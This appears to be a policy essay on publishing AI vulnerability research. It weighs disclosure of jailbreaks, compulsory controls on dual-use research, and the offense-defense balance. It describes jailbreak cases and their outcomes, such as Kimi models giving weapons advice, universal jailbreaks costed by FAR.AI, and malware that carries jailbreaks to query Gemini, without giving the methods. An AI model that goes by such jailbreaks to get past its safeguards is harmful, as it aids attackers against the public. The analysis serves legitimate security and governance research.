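Moonshot also criticised the decision to publish, according to Ynet's *פרצת אבטחה מסוכנת* ("Dangerous security breach"). Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, replied that Moonshot had known since 27 July and that Mindgard had withheld the key details of its method. The public therefore learned that the safeguards had failed, but not how to defeat them. Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* notes that Mindgard had not established whether the advice on weapons would work.

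Mindgard waited about half the customary 90 days. Moonshot's complaint would be stronger if Mindgard had published the method, or if Moonshot had replied and asked for more time. A longer wait would also have done little for people with their own copies of the models. Moonshot had released K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Mindgard sent its first email on 27 July, when even an immediate reply would have left almost no time for a repair before the weights were due.

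Coordinated disclosure relies on the vendor to acknowledge the report, repair the flaw and agree on a delay before publication. When the vendor does not answer, the researcher has to decide alone when to publish. Mindgard could still withhold its method without anyone's cooperation, but it could not force a repair by reporting the flaw privately.

According to Mindgard, a journalist's question achieved what two emails had not. This is a single case, told mainly by a firm that benefits from publicity, but it fits LayerX's experience with the Claude loophole. Press attention is an unreliable substitute for a reporting procedure, because a chatbot that discusses biological weapons makes a much better story than a technical flaw found by an unknown student. FLARE-AI could make it easier to alert several organisations at once, but none of the seven AI developers that Longpre and colleagues consulted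 while designing it was Chinese.

A developer that responds can still change its next model. In October 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had removed hacking-related data from the model's training. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81.0% on the company's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the change, and that nobody had independently verified the figures. The change does not concern biological weapons.

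## The case for compulsory control

Voluntary restraint works only while everyone who could publish agrees to hold back, and with GPT-2 one dissenting group was enough to end it. Supporters of compulsory control conclude that someone other than the researcher must be able to say no. Their proposals range from government review of a few biological AI models to an international ban on some kinds of AI research.

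### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine a team of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Publishing the discovery could help others prepare defences, or help someone build a weapon. Most of the team want to keep quiet, but one member mentions the discovery at a conference and the details soon spread. All of the scientists mean well but disagree about what is best, and the one most optimistic about publication decides for all of them.

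Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. In their model, each person estimates how much good or harm an action would do and acts if the estimate is above zero. The estimates contain random errors and are too high as often as too low. If the action is harmful, the group's average estimate will probably be negative, but the action still happens if any one person's estimate is above zero, which is more likely in a larger group. When the true harm is as large as the typical error (one standard deviation), a single person has about a 16% chance of wrongly going ahead. With four people, the chance that at least one does so is about 50%.

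The same reasoning applies to publication. Suppose n groups have the same dangerous finding and each independently decides whether to publish it, with probability p of doing so. Each group stays silent with probability 1 − p, so all of them stay silent with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and at least one publishes with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 2%, the probability that at least one group publishes is about 18% for 10 groups and 87% for 100. If a government or a group of universities gained perfect control over 60 of the 100, the probability that at least one of the other 40 would publish is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. To bring it below 10%, control would have to cover 95 of the 100.

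These numbers are illustrative, and the 2% is an assumption. It is also a strong assumption that the groups decide independently, because real groups read the same papers, talk to each other and share funders. If all 100 always reached the same decision, the probability of publication would be 2% instead of 87%. The formula also uses the same p for every group, although the groups that are hardest to control may be the keenest to publish. If each of the 40 uncontrolled groups had a 5% chance of publishing, the probability of publication would again be 87%.

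Bostrom and colleagues propose a moral norm, not compulsion. Under it, people who could act alone defer to existing laws and customs, hold a vote, or ask themselves how a vote would go. They also calculate how much more cautious a rational person should be when others could act too. In one version of the model, each of two people should act only if their estimate is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero, and each of four only if it is at least one standard deviation above. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, a LessWrong post, likewise objects to treating the curse as a flaw in all collective action, since people who know they are fallible will hold back more.

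This remedy works only on people who adopt it. Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence* draws on 42 interviews from 2019 to 2021 to study how AI researchers tried to change the way they share risky work, including the staged release of GPT-2. He found that progress was slow and that researchers and their institutions resisted the changes, and he concluded that the existing scientific field gives new rules "an insecure footing". A compulsory rule would also bind the researchers who resisted.

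Under compulsory control, giving more bodies the power to veto a paper suppresses more harmless work as well as more dangerous work. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse also applies when any one member of a group can block an action, as each permanent member of the UN Security Council can. If ten bodies could each veto a paper, and each independently had a 2% chance of wrongly vetoing a harmless one, they would block about 18% of harmless papers.

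Bostrom and colleagues raise another objection to their own argument, this one from history. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of the American war in Vietnam, although most of his colleagues with access presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is not clear whether conformity would have done more good than harm in the past. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, another forum post, uses this concession against them. They reply that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded better than those who did damage. They add that scholars used to be too deferential, so some recklessness may have been a useful correction, whereas science now rewards people for being original and first. This is plausible for AI research, but a regulator could not use it to estimate how many valuable findings a veto would suppress.

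### Institutions as gates

The most moderate proposal would extend a kind of review that biologists already know, US federal oversight of dual-use research, which is research that can be used for good or harm. This oversight has mostly bound laboratories that take federal money. *Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology (AIxBio)*, a short policy briefing from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, recommends that Congress extend it to the private sector and to in silico work, which is done entirely on computers. The Center also wants standards for testing biological AI and a process for deciding which sensitive data sets should be available only to approved users.

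Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues from the Center and several universities made the case at more length in *AI and biosecurity*, published in *Science* in August 2024. They note that society does not rely on scientists' promises alone to protect volunteers in medical trials or to contain live Ebola virus. They expect voluntary checks on biological AI models to fail because academics are under pressure to publish quickly, most model developers know little about biosecurity, and there is no standard way to assess the risk.

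One example is Evo, a model trained on genetic sequences. Its developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and other complex organisms out of its training data to make it less useful for designing them. They then published the weights, as academics normally do. Within weeks, other scientists had retrained Evo on viruses that infect humans. Those viruses were harmless, but the retraining had undone the developers' precaution.

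Bloomfield and colleagues would therefore give a federal agency the power to test certain biological models before release and to impose safety measures, such as keeping the weights private. The power would cover models trained with very large amounts of computing (they suggest more than 10²⁶ operations) and smaller ones trained on especially sensitive data. It would apply whoever paid for the work, so private companies and independent developers would have to comply if their models met the criteria. An American rule would not reach everyone, since 58% of the 59 publications on biological models that they examined had an author in the United States.

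The main objection is that such reviews would slow research and limit academic freedom. Bloomfield and colleagues reply that the rule would cover very few models, that the agency should have enough money to decide quickly, and that officials should start from a presumption of openness. This is a good answer for biologists, most of whom the rule would never affect, but such a narrow rule would also miss most dangerous capability findings. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot, or tests it on virology questions, is not releasing a biological model. The Center's broader proposal to oversee in silico research might cover such a study, depending on how Congress defined the term. Someone would still have to carry out the review, and a hobbyist has no institution to do it.

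### Control of inputs

Another approach leaves people free to publish their conclusions but restricts the data or models needed to do something dangerous. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, apply it to training data for biological models. They sort new data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what a model could learn from it.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Main condition of access |
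|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | None |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect complex organisms | Managed access |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics spread between species, survive or escape detection | Proof of identity |
| 3 | How viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease or resist immunity and treatment | Approval of the intended use |
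| 4 | What makes potential pandemic viruses worse than their known natural forms | Screening before access |

At the upper levels, scientists would work inside a trusted research environment, a secure computer system that holds the data. They would send their programs to the data, and the system's operators would check the results before releasing them. Health researchers in England already use patient records in this way.

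There is some evidence that withholding data limits what a model can do. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect complex organisms out of its training data, and the model did badly at predicting how mutations affect human viruses. Retraining it on human viruses improved related predictions, including predictions of which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity.

Under the plan, Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. Researchers would classify their data before collecting it, a committee would check the classification by a fixed deadline, and researchers could appeal. The rules would apply to every scientist, whether or not the government funded the work. They would also indirectly affect hobbyists, who could not train models on data they cannot get. Producing such data takes money and expertise, while computing power and programming skill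 are now easy to find.

Such controls would limit open science. Bloomfield and colleagues answer that most data would stay open, that officials should lift restrictions during a serious outbreak, and that developers could publish their models more freely if the most dangerous training data were controlled. They are less sure about the science behind the levels. Their scheme assumes that a model needs detailed laboratory measurements to learn dangerous properties, but some models already predict how well a virus will survive and spread from genetic sequences alone. The plan also covers only newly created data, so anything already public would stay public. It also would not stop a general chatbot from giving the kind of laboratory advice that the Virology Capabilities Test measures.

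In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) proposes controlling the model itself. He argues that developers cannot make a powerful model safe by publishing some details and withholding others, because users then know either too little to use it or enough to use it for anything. Microsoft researchers, for example, worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive text, so they published it without the code that turns its calculations into sentences. Users either could not run it or found substitute code online and had the whole system.

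Under structured access, the developer keeps the model on its own servers and lets people use it through a website or a programming interface, so users never have a copy to alter. OpenAI's GPT-3 was an early example. The developer can decide who may use the model and for what, watch for abuse, close accounts, and withdraw a function that proves dangerous. The approach also reaches people without an employer or a university, because they need the developer's permission just as a professor does.

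Running such a service is expensive, so Shevlane suggests a shared platform where academic laboratories could host their models and experts would decide which functions each user could access. The controls would be compulsory for users, but developers could choose whether to adopt them unless a government required it, which Shevlane raises as a possibility. The scheme would not control open-weight models that people have already downloaded, and a user with permission could still publish what a model does.

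Critics object that structured access gives too much power to AI companies, which could refuse access for commercial reasons and would answer to nobody. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules and require companies to admit outside researchers. Without such outside rules, the companies would remain in charge. Shevlane also doubts that handing out models spreads power evenly. When handcuffs become widely available, he argues, police forces gain more than other people because only the police have the legal right to make arrests.

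### Prohibition by states

The most sweeping proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that believes superintelligence (AI much more intelligent than humans) would probably cause human extinction if companies built it with today's methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban the largest training runs, put most AI chips under supervision and outlaw some research.

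The research ban mainly covers methods for building stronger systems, including better ways of training general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training across sites to avoid inspection, and advances in AI chips. A paper reporting a jailbreak or a model's score on a virology test would normally fall outside it. The proposal still shows what a full prohibition on publishing would involve. Member states would have to prevent prohibited research and could not fund, host, teach or publish it. Each state would set penalties for violations and create a secure channel for researchers who made a forbidden discovery by accident.

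Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they consider it necessary because better methods undermine limits on computing. They cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third each year. If that continued, ordinary home computers would eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous, and governments would have to monitor them too.

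The treaty would restrict independent researchers through equipment limits and criminal law. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a supervised site. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect very few hobbyists. The research ban would apply to everyone, however little equipment they had. Scher and colleagues think states could monitor the most relevant people because there are so few of them, and the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They suggest that governments begin by controlling funding and publication, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs.

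*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a follow-up on enforcement, lists "rogue academics and less-resourced researchers" among the likely violators. It describes 28 possible measures, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers and compulsory review of sensitive papers before publication. Inspectors could also read what researchers post online, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors the scientific literature for signs of secret nuclear work. This monitoring would catch people who publish openly out of conviction, but only after others could read their findings.

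Small experiments would be much harder to find. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind two leading open-weight models, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with less computing power than eight H100s provide. He knows of no reliable way to detect every group of chips that size. He relies more on deterrence, and guesses that criminal penalties would cut total effort on frontier research to 1–10% of its earlier level.

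Deterrence could in principle achieve more than control of particular institutions, because it lowers every group's chance of publishing. In the worked example, a law that cut that chance from 2% to 0.2% would reduce the chance that at least one of the 100 groups publishes from 87% to 18%. Perfect control of 60 groups reduced it only to 55%. But Scher's guess concerns research that needs skilled people and, usually, large experiments to confirm that an idea works. He expects rogue researchers to make slow progress, if any, so MIRI's plan could survive a few violations. A ban on publishing jailbreaks could fail after one violation, because every reader could copy the published method.

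The most serious objection is that a state could abuse these powers. Scher accepts that governments could use the same measures to repress political opposition, suppress legitimate research or extend surveillance. Scher and colleagues reply that an uncontrolled race is more dangerous to freedom, because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. They propose narrow powers, joint international control and transparency as safeguards. They also cite existing secrecy laws, including an American rule that makes nuclear-weapons information secret by default, but note that its constitutionality is unresolved.

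Scher and colleagues' argument depends on how likely and how close superintelligence is. Someone who accepts MIRI's view of the danger can reasonably accept monitoring of researchers as the lesser evil. The argument is much weaker for monitoring people who test chatbots, since their papers do not make the systems more capable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments still lack the political will to adopt their treaty, and they offer a version that would begin with voluntary transparency and build up in stages.

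## Do published findings help attackers more than defenders?

Supporters of open publication assume that defenders usually gain more from a finding than attackers do, and supporters of compulsory control often assume the reverse. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, then both at Oxford, broke the question into parts that people can answer for one finding at a time. Their framework compares how much a publication helps people misuse a technology with how much it helps others prevent the misuse. It leaves out the benefits of open science beyond security, so a finding that fails the test might still be worth publishing.

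### What attackers gain

Publication gives attackers nothing if they would have had the knowledge anyway, whether by discovering it themselves or getting it from one another. They might also read it in another research group's paper, but Shevlane and Dafoe tell researchers to ignore that possibility when deciding whether to publish. If every group publishes because another group soon will, everything gets published without anyone asking whether it should be. They want each researcher to ask what decision the whole field ought to make. That is sensible advice for people drafting a common rule, but it is harder to follow for a researcher who knows that a rival's paper is due next week.

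Attackers must also hear of a result, understand it and have whatever else the attack requires. Some papers contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without money, equipment or years of training. Research meant for defence can help attackers too, since they can learn from a detector's design what to avoid.

The people who gain most from a published finding are skilled enough to apply it but not skilled enough to make it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range of skill the "Goldilocks zone", and its width depends on what the researchers release. It extends up to very capable attackers if the release contains an insight that only a few scientists in the world could have had, and down to beginners if it includes ready-made code.

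### What defenders gain

A warning helps defenders little if they already knew of the danger. If they did not know, its value depends on how many people start working on a remedy, whether an effective one exists, and how easily defenders can adopt it.

Ordinary software does well on these points because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it over the internet. Locks do much worse. In 2003 a computer-security researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. The only complete remedy was for each building to give up its master-key system. Nuclear engineering does worse still, because the blueprint of a centrifuge does not help anyone protect people from nuclear weapons.

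Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes security worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research does. Their examples mostly concern AI that imitates people. In 2019, criminals used artificial speech to fake a chief executive's voice on the telephone. No software patch can prevent this kind of fraud by changing people's habit of recognising each other by voice.

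A chatbot jailbreak is closer to a software flaw than these examples are, because the company that runs the model can change its filters for every user at once. But the jailbreak may produce answers about viruses or power grids, where weaknesses are as hard to fix as they are in locks. The 2020 conclusion therefore applies better to the harm a jailbreak can lead to than to the jailbreak itself.

### A test score and a working jailbreak

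The framework gives different answers for a score on the Virology Capabilities Test and for a universal jailbreak published in full.

| Question | Virology score | Universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers have it anyway? | Specialists could judge the model's answers themselves; beginners could not | Often, if the safeguards are weak; seldom, if they are strong |
| Can attackers use it? | Only to choose a model | Yes, by copying it |
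| Can defenders act on it? | Developers can add safeguards and governments can write rules | The developer can, but a private report would be enough |
| How fast does a remedy spread? | At once on a company's servers, never to downloaded copies | The same, and variants may still work |

A beginner can learn from a score that the model's confident advice is often right, which they could not have found out themselves, but the score does not include the advice. Defenders gained more from it, including xAI's promise of safeguards. Publication probably helps defenders more than attackers, though this is less clear for open-weight models, where the warning can only influence the next release.

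A developer can respond to a jailbreak using a private report, so publishing the details mainly informs people who cannot fix the weakness. Other developers whose models share it are an exception.

How much a published jailbreak helps attackers also depends on the resources they would have needed to find one themselves. FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measured this in July 2026. According to its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it collected more than 60 publicly documented techniques, wrote software to combine them, and ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four leading models. The harmful requests concerned chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and computer attacks. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the requests in one of these fields.

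It found 448 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5, at about $58 for the first, and 249 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278. It found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol after spending the equivalent of more than $14,200 on the search. This suggests that publishing a working method does the most harm where the safeguards are best. A paper containing a jailbreak for Grok would have saved a competent attacker very little, while one for Fable 5 would have saved a great deal. However, finding no jailbreaks with this set of attacks doesn't show that none exist. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, from August 2026, reports that a universal jailbreak got GPT-5.6 Sol to assist with cyberattacks.

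The same results show that defences spread unevenly. Publication had given all four developers the information they needed to defend against the techniques, but only two had built defences that held. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, a FAR.AI researcher attributes the progress in safeguards to targeted investment, such as separate filters around a model, rather than to more capable models. An attacker refused by one model can try another, so the slowest developer determines much of the risk.

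A developer that acts on a finding can do so quickly. In June 2026 Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards against hacking, which led the American government to restrict the model temporarily. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company trained a new filter in about two weeks and that it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless programming requests than the earlier safeguards did. This drawback affects every user of the model, and software patches seldom have one like it.

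### What attackers have done with public jailbreaks

Google's threat intelligence group, which tracks hackers and spies, has described several times how they use the company's Gemini models. Its first full account, *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025), described the jailbreak attempts as basic and based on public prompts. Computer Weekly quotes Google as having seen a "handful" of such cases, all low-effort experiments. In one of them, Fortune (2025) reports, a group tried several public jailbreaks to get Gemini to write attack code in Python. State-backed groups from more than 20 countries were using Gemini at the time, and TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini* notes that none had found new techniques or vulnerabilities.

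This is direct evidence that attackers use published jailbreaks, but it also suggests that few did so and that they put little work into it. A public prompt may also come from a forum rather than a researcher's paper. Google can report only the misuse it detects in its own product, and a jailbreak that works well is harder to detect than one that Gemini refuses. The company also has an interest in showing that its safeguards hold.

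By 2026 misuse had become more serious, but the jailbreaks that Google described were still simple. In November 2025, Google (2025) said that attackers had moved from using AI as an office tool to running malicious software that queries a model during an attack. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, analyses one such program, which infects Android phones and contains a simple jailbreak so that it can query Gemini from the victim's device. It also describes state-backed groups using equally simple jailbreaks to look for flaws in routers and other equipment. According to the report, attackers had not achieved "breakthrough capabilities" against the core security of leading models.

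The May report suggests why more elaborate jailbreaks have not been necessary. Attackers mostly use language models as everyone else does, to look things up and solve technical problems, and there is little reason for a model to refuse such requests. Many of their efforts go into obtaining accounts. They use public software to register accounts in bulk, pool them and hide who is behind them, so losing one matters little. Google also reports the first case in which it believes criminals used AI to develop an attack on a previously unknown software flaw. It does not think they used Gemini, and it does not say whether they had to get past any model's safeguards.

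Attackers who cannot make a jailbreak work may also be able to buy one. In February 2026 Google described an "underground jailbreak ecosystem" of malicious services on illicit marketplaces. AI Frontiers says Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks. Such sellers extend the Goldilocks zone downwards, since their customers need money but no skill. The sellers could just as easily draw on published research as on their own experiments, and the threat reports do not show which they use.

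All this evidence comes from cybercrime and espionage, where many attackers make many attempts. We can infer very little from it about someone who wants help with a biological weapon. Such a person might need a jailbreak only once, and a company might never learn that it had worked.

### How far the comparison with software holds

Security specialists generally believe that reporting software flaws responsibly does more good than harm. Anthropic cites this belief in its July 2026 account of Fable 5's safeguards and notes that the American government shares it. But the company makes an exception for exploits, the software used to attack a flaw. Attackers sometimes build these from public reports or by studying what a patch repaired, so Anthropic blocks Fable 5 from generating them automatically. Its policy thus distinguishes between disclosing a flaw and providing a working attack, much as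 partial publication does for AI findings.

The threat reports complicate this favourable view, because a published flaw can remain useful to attackers after it has been repaired. Google found attackers experimenting with a public collection of more than 85,000 software flaws that a Chinese reporting platform had gathered between 2010 and 2016. Someone had repackaged the collection so that an AI model could learn to spot similar mistakes elsewhere. Carlini publishes repaired flaws because other programmers can learn from them, but attackers can evidently learn from them too, and both groups can now use AI models to read them.

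A state-backed group that Google calls APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to an AI to analyse publicly catalogued flaws and check sample exploits. Google thinks the resulting collection of attacks would be impractical to manage without AI. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, AI makes published research easier to apply, so more attackers fall within the Goldilocks zone. The belief that disclosure favours defenders dates from a time when a person had to read each report. It may still be right, because defenders can also automate their repairs, but past experience is now weaker evidence for it.

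Jailbreaks are also harder to fix completely than software flaws, because variants can survive a fix. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to them. Publishing a method after the developer has acted is therefore riskier for a jailbreak than for a software flaw.

### Grading a jailbreak

Until 2026 the industry had no common way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic proposed four criteria on 30 June, when it announced Fable 5's return. It also said it was drafting a framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive use of a less restricted model.

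*Capability gain* is how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, including weaker AI models. *Breadth* is how many different harmful tasks it works on. *Ease of weaponization* is how easily it can be turned into an attack, given the effort and skill required, and *discoverability* is how easily an attacker can get hold of it. Anthropic judged the Amazon finding minor largely on capability gain. In its own tests, several weaker models found the same software flaws, and every model it tried could demonstrate how to exploit the flaw in question.

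A draft followed in July. It covers only computer attacks and has five levels, from "informational" to "critical". Anthropic intended each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain gets the lowest level, whatever its other scores. For other jailbreaks, the sum of the four scores sets a minimum level. Reviewers may raise that level, for example if nobody can repair the weakness soon, but they may not lower it.

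A jailbreak's capability gain changes as other tools improve. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would score zero for capability gain.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of a very similar scheme. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes it and suggests, without confirmation, that Anthropic was involved. The Forum renamed three of the criteria and scores each from 0 to 3. Capability gain and scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. The scheme is not yet final.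 The Forum invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on it in the meantime. Kumari, in *Explained*, adds that it still has to be tested on different jailbreaks.

Two hypothetical findings show how the scores work. In the first, a student posts a jailbreak that gets a leading model to point out one weakness in a common program, which free tools would also have found. Any beginner can use the jailbreak. In the second, a laboratory spends heavily on computing and finds a jailbreak that gets a model to both discover new flaws and write malicious software, as if it had no safeguards. This jailbreak takes some skill to use, but the laboratory, after first reporting it privately, publishes it with a script that automates it.

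| Criterion | Student's jailbreak | Laboratory's, reported privately | Laboratory's, published with a script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Capability scope | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Ease of deployment | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Ease of discovery | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Adding the scores would give the student's jailbreak 6 points and the private report 7, making them look almost equally serious. The Forum avoids this by using capability gain to limit the final rating, so the jailbreak stays at the bottom. Developers should still address a jailbreak rated zero, but through their ordinary procedures.

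Publication raises the laboratory's total from 7 to the maximum of 12, entirely through the two likelihood scores. Those scores would barely rise if the laboratory announced that the safeguard fails but withheld the method. The framework therefore supports this compromise, which advocates of voluntary restraint already recommend. It also suggests when the laboratory could publish the method, since the capability gain falls as other tools improve.

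However, none of the four criteria measures what defenders would gain, so the framework covers only half of Shevlane and Dafoe's question. Developers can use it to decide which jailbreak to fix first, but it doesn't show whether a researcher should publish. It also doesn't count how many companies a jailbreak affects. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a rival scheme from a programme that takes reports of AI flaws, bases 40% of its score on the share of developers and models affected. The rest depends on how many subjects the jailbreak works on and how dangerous the answers are.

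The companies that drafted the criteria will also grade failures of their own products. The most important score, capability gain, requires a comparison with other tools. The developer is usually best placed to make that comparison, but has a reason to favour its own product. After the Amazon report, Anthropic had government researchers test its safeguards, and they agreed that the safeguards were very strong. An outside body could check capability gain scores in the same way.

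### The records that would settle it

Shevlane and Dafoe's framework sets out what to measure, but someone would still have to collect the data. The most useful record would cover many jailbreaks, published and privately reported, and show how often people tried each one before and after publication, how often it worked, what they asked for and when the developer fixed it. A rise in attempts after publication would show that people were using the published jailbreak, and faster fixes would show that publication helped defenders. Researchers may be more willing to publish jailbreaks that are mild or already fixed, which would make publication look safer than it is. Developers and researchers could correct for this by randomly choosing how long to delay each publication.

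AI companies hold much of this information in their logs. Google's May report describes individual cases but gives no figures for how many people tried a public jailbreak or what share succeeded. Companies probably withhold such figures because the logs contain users' private conversations, and because attackers could use success rates to choose methods and a list of detected attempts to work out what the company misses. High numbers would also embarrass the companies. Anthropic has promised to notify the American government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, so officials may learn more about uptake than outside researchers do.

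iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the security firm Gray Swan launched an independent public tracker of 17 tests in December 2026 because most public data on model safety comes from the models' developers. The tracker measures how models behave under test, so it does not show what attackers do with published methods. No company has logs of how people use open-weight models on their own machines.

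## Do credit and prize money outweigh restraint?

A researcher deciding whether to publish a working jailbreak has personal rewards to consider as well as the risk of helping attackers. A paper can bring citations and job offers, while an AI company may pay tens of thousands of dollars for the same finding if the researcher keeps quiet. Bloomfield and colleagues expect voluntary checks on biological AI models to fail partly because academics are under pressure to publish quickly. If the same pressure drives work on jailbreaks, appeals to restraint will achieve little unless someone changes the rewards.

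### How an attack paper earns credit

Scientists credit a discovery to whoever makes it public first. In machine learning, that is usually whoever posts the first preprint, because conferences take months to accept a paper. Reviewers ask what a paper adds to earlier work, so a group that publishes second has to show that its method is different or better.

Citations also favour the first version of an attack. Anyone who proposes a defence has to test it against known attacks, and cites the papers that introduced them. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) analysed 863 papers that discuss attacks on language models. GCG, an automated way of generating jailbreaks published in 2023, appears in 376 of them. In his essay *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025), Javier Rando notes that researchers still test defences with the original GCG rather than its slightly improved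 successors. Benchmarks add to this advantage, because researchers who use one have reason to cite the papers its attacks come from. HarmBench, a common test of safeguards, includes three versions of GCG among its 18 attack methods.

Hobbyists can lose this credit to academics. Iyer and colleagues used an AI model to trace attacks to their original papers, then checked 100 of the results and found 14 wrong. A common mistake was crediting an attack from an online community to the first academics who studied it.

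Press coverage comes faster than citations, and journalists do not wait for peer review. SecurityWeek covered a researcher's claim to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 even though Anthropic disputed it. The company said that some of the outputs had not come from the model and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information.

It is hard to say how much a jailbreak paper helps a career, but a public record does help. OpenAI asks applicants to its private bounty programme about their affiliation and experience, and published attacks are an obvious way to show experience. Publishing can therefore lead to paid work that the researcher is not allowed to publish.

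### What a 90-day delay can cost

Suppose two groups find the same jailbreak on 1 March. The first reports it to the developer and agrees to say nothing until 30 May. The second posts a preprint on 15 March, and people building defences begin to cite it and test against its method. The first group's silence no longer protects anyone, because the method is public. When the first group submits its paper to a conference, reviewers can find the preprint and ask what is new. On 30 May the group posts its own paper, in which it has to cite the preprint and can claim only that it found the jailbreak independently.

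If the chance that a rival publishes is 2% in any week, a researcher who waits 13 weeks has about a 23% risk of being scooped. At 5% a week, the risk is about 49%. These rates are only illustrations, but rivals do sometimes publish close together. Someone else published Carlini's model-copying attack a week after he did.

The best available count suggests that researchers rarely rediscover an attack that others have already published. Iyer and colleagues identified 2,521 distinct attacks in the papers they studied and looked for false claims of novelty. They reviewed 76 doubtful cases by hand and found only five in which a paper had rediscovered an attack without crediting the earlier work. But they could easily have missed a rediscovery under another name, since GCG alone had 29 names. They also could not count groups that gave up on a paper after a rival published first. Researchers may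 fear losing priority more than the risk justifies, but that fear can still make them hurry.

Much of the delay can overlap with peer review, which takes months anyway. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) quotes the organisers of a leading security conference, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, who consider 45 to 90 days between disclosure and publication consistent with authors' ethical duties. A group that reports a flaw when it submits its paper therefore gives up only the early preprint. The Partnership on AI suggests using a cryptographic hash, which would prove when the group had written the paper. But other researchers cannot build on a paper they have not seen, so a rival that published first would still collect the early citations.

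### Rando's complaint about repetition

In his essay, presented at ICLR 2025, Rando compares jailbreak research to the years computer-vision researchers spent competing for higher scores on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. He thinks academics now compete for slightly higher success rates using well-known weaknesses. His typical example is a paper that modifies a known method and reports a 5% improvement.

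He wants researchers to avoid new jailbreaks unless they have a very good reason. He argues that conferences should accept papers that break a defence its makers claim is robust, uncover a new kind of weakness, or examine a new kind of system. A small change that gets an old attack past a patch contributes little, because researchers already know that patches leave the underlying weakness in place.

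Rando supports his claim with a survey of the literature and examples of repetition, but he does not count how many papers are repetitive. Data from Iyer and colleagues partly support him. One family of automated methods in their collection contains 57 attacks, 40 of which their authors had presented as new.

He also records replies from colleagues. Some said that researchers are poor judges of their own work's importance, and he agrees that they should consult outsiders while planning a project. Others argued that even minor papers bring people into the field and build knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. He largely accepts this but would rather have those people work on more promising problems. Another reply was that products are becoming harder to jailbreak. He answers that most of the progress comes from the many components added around closed models, and that attackers have still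 broken every system in some way.

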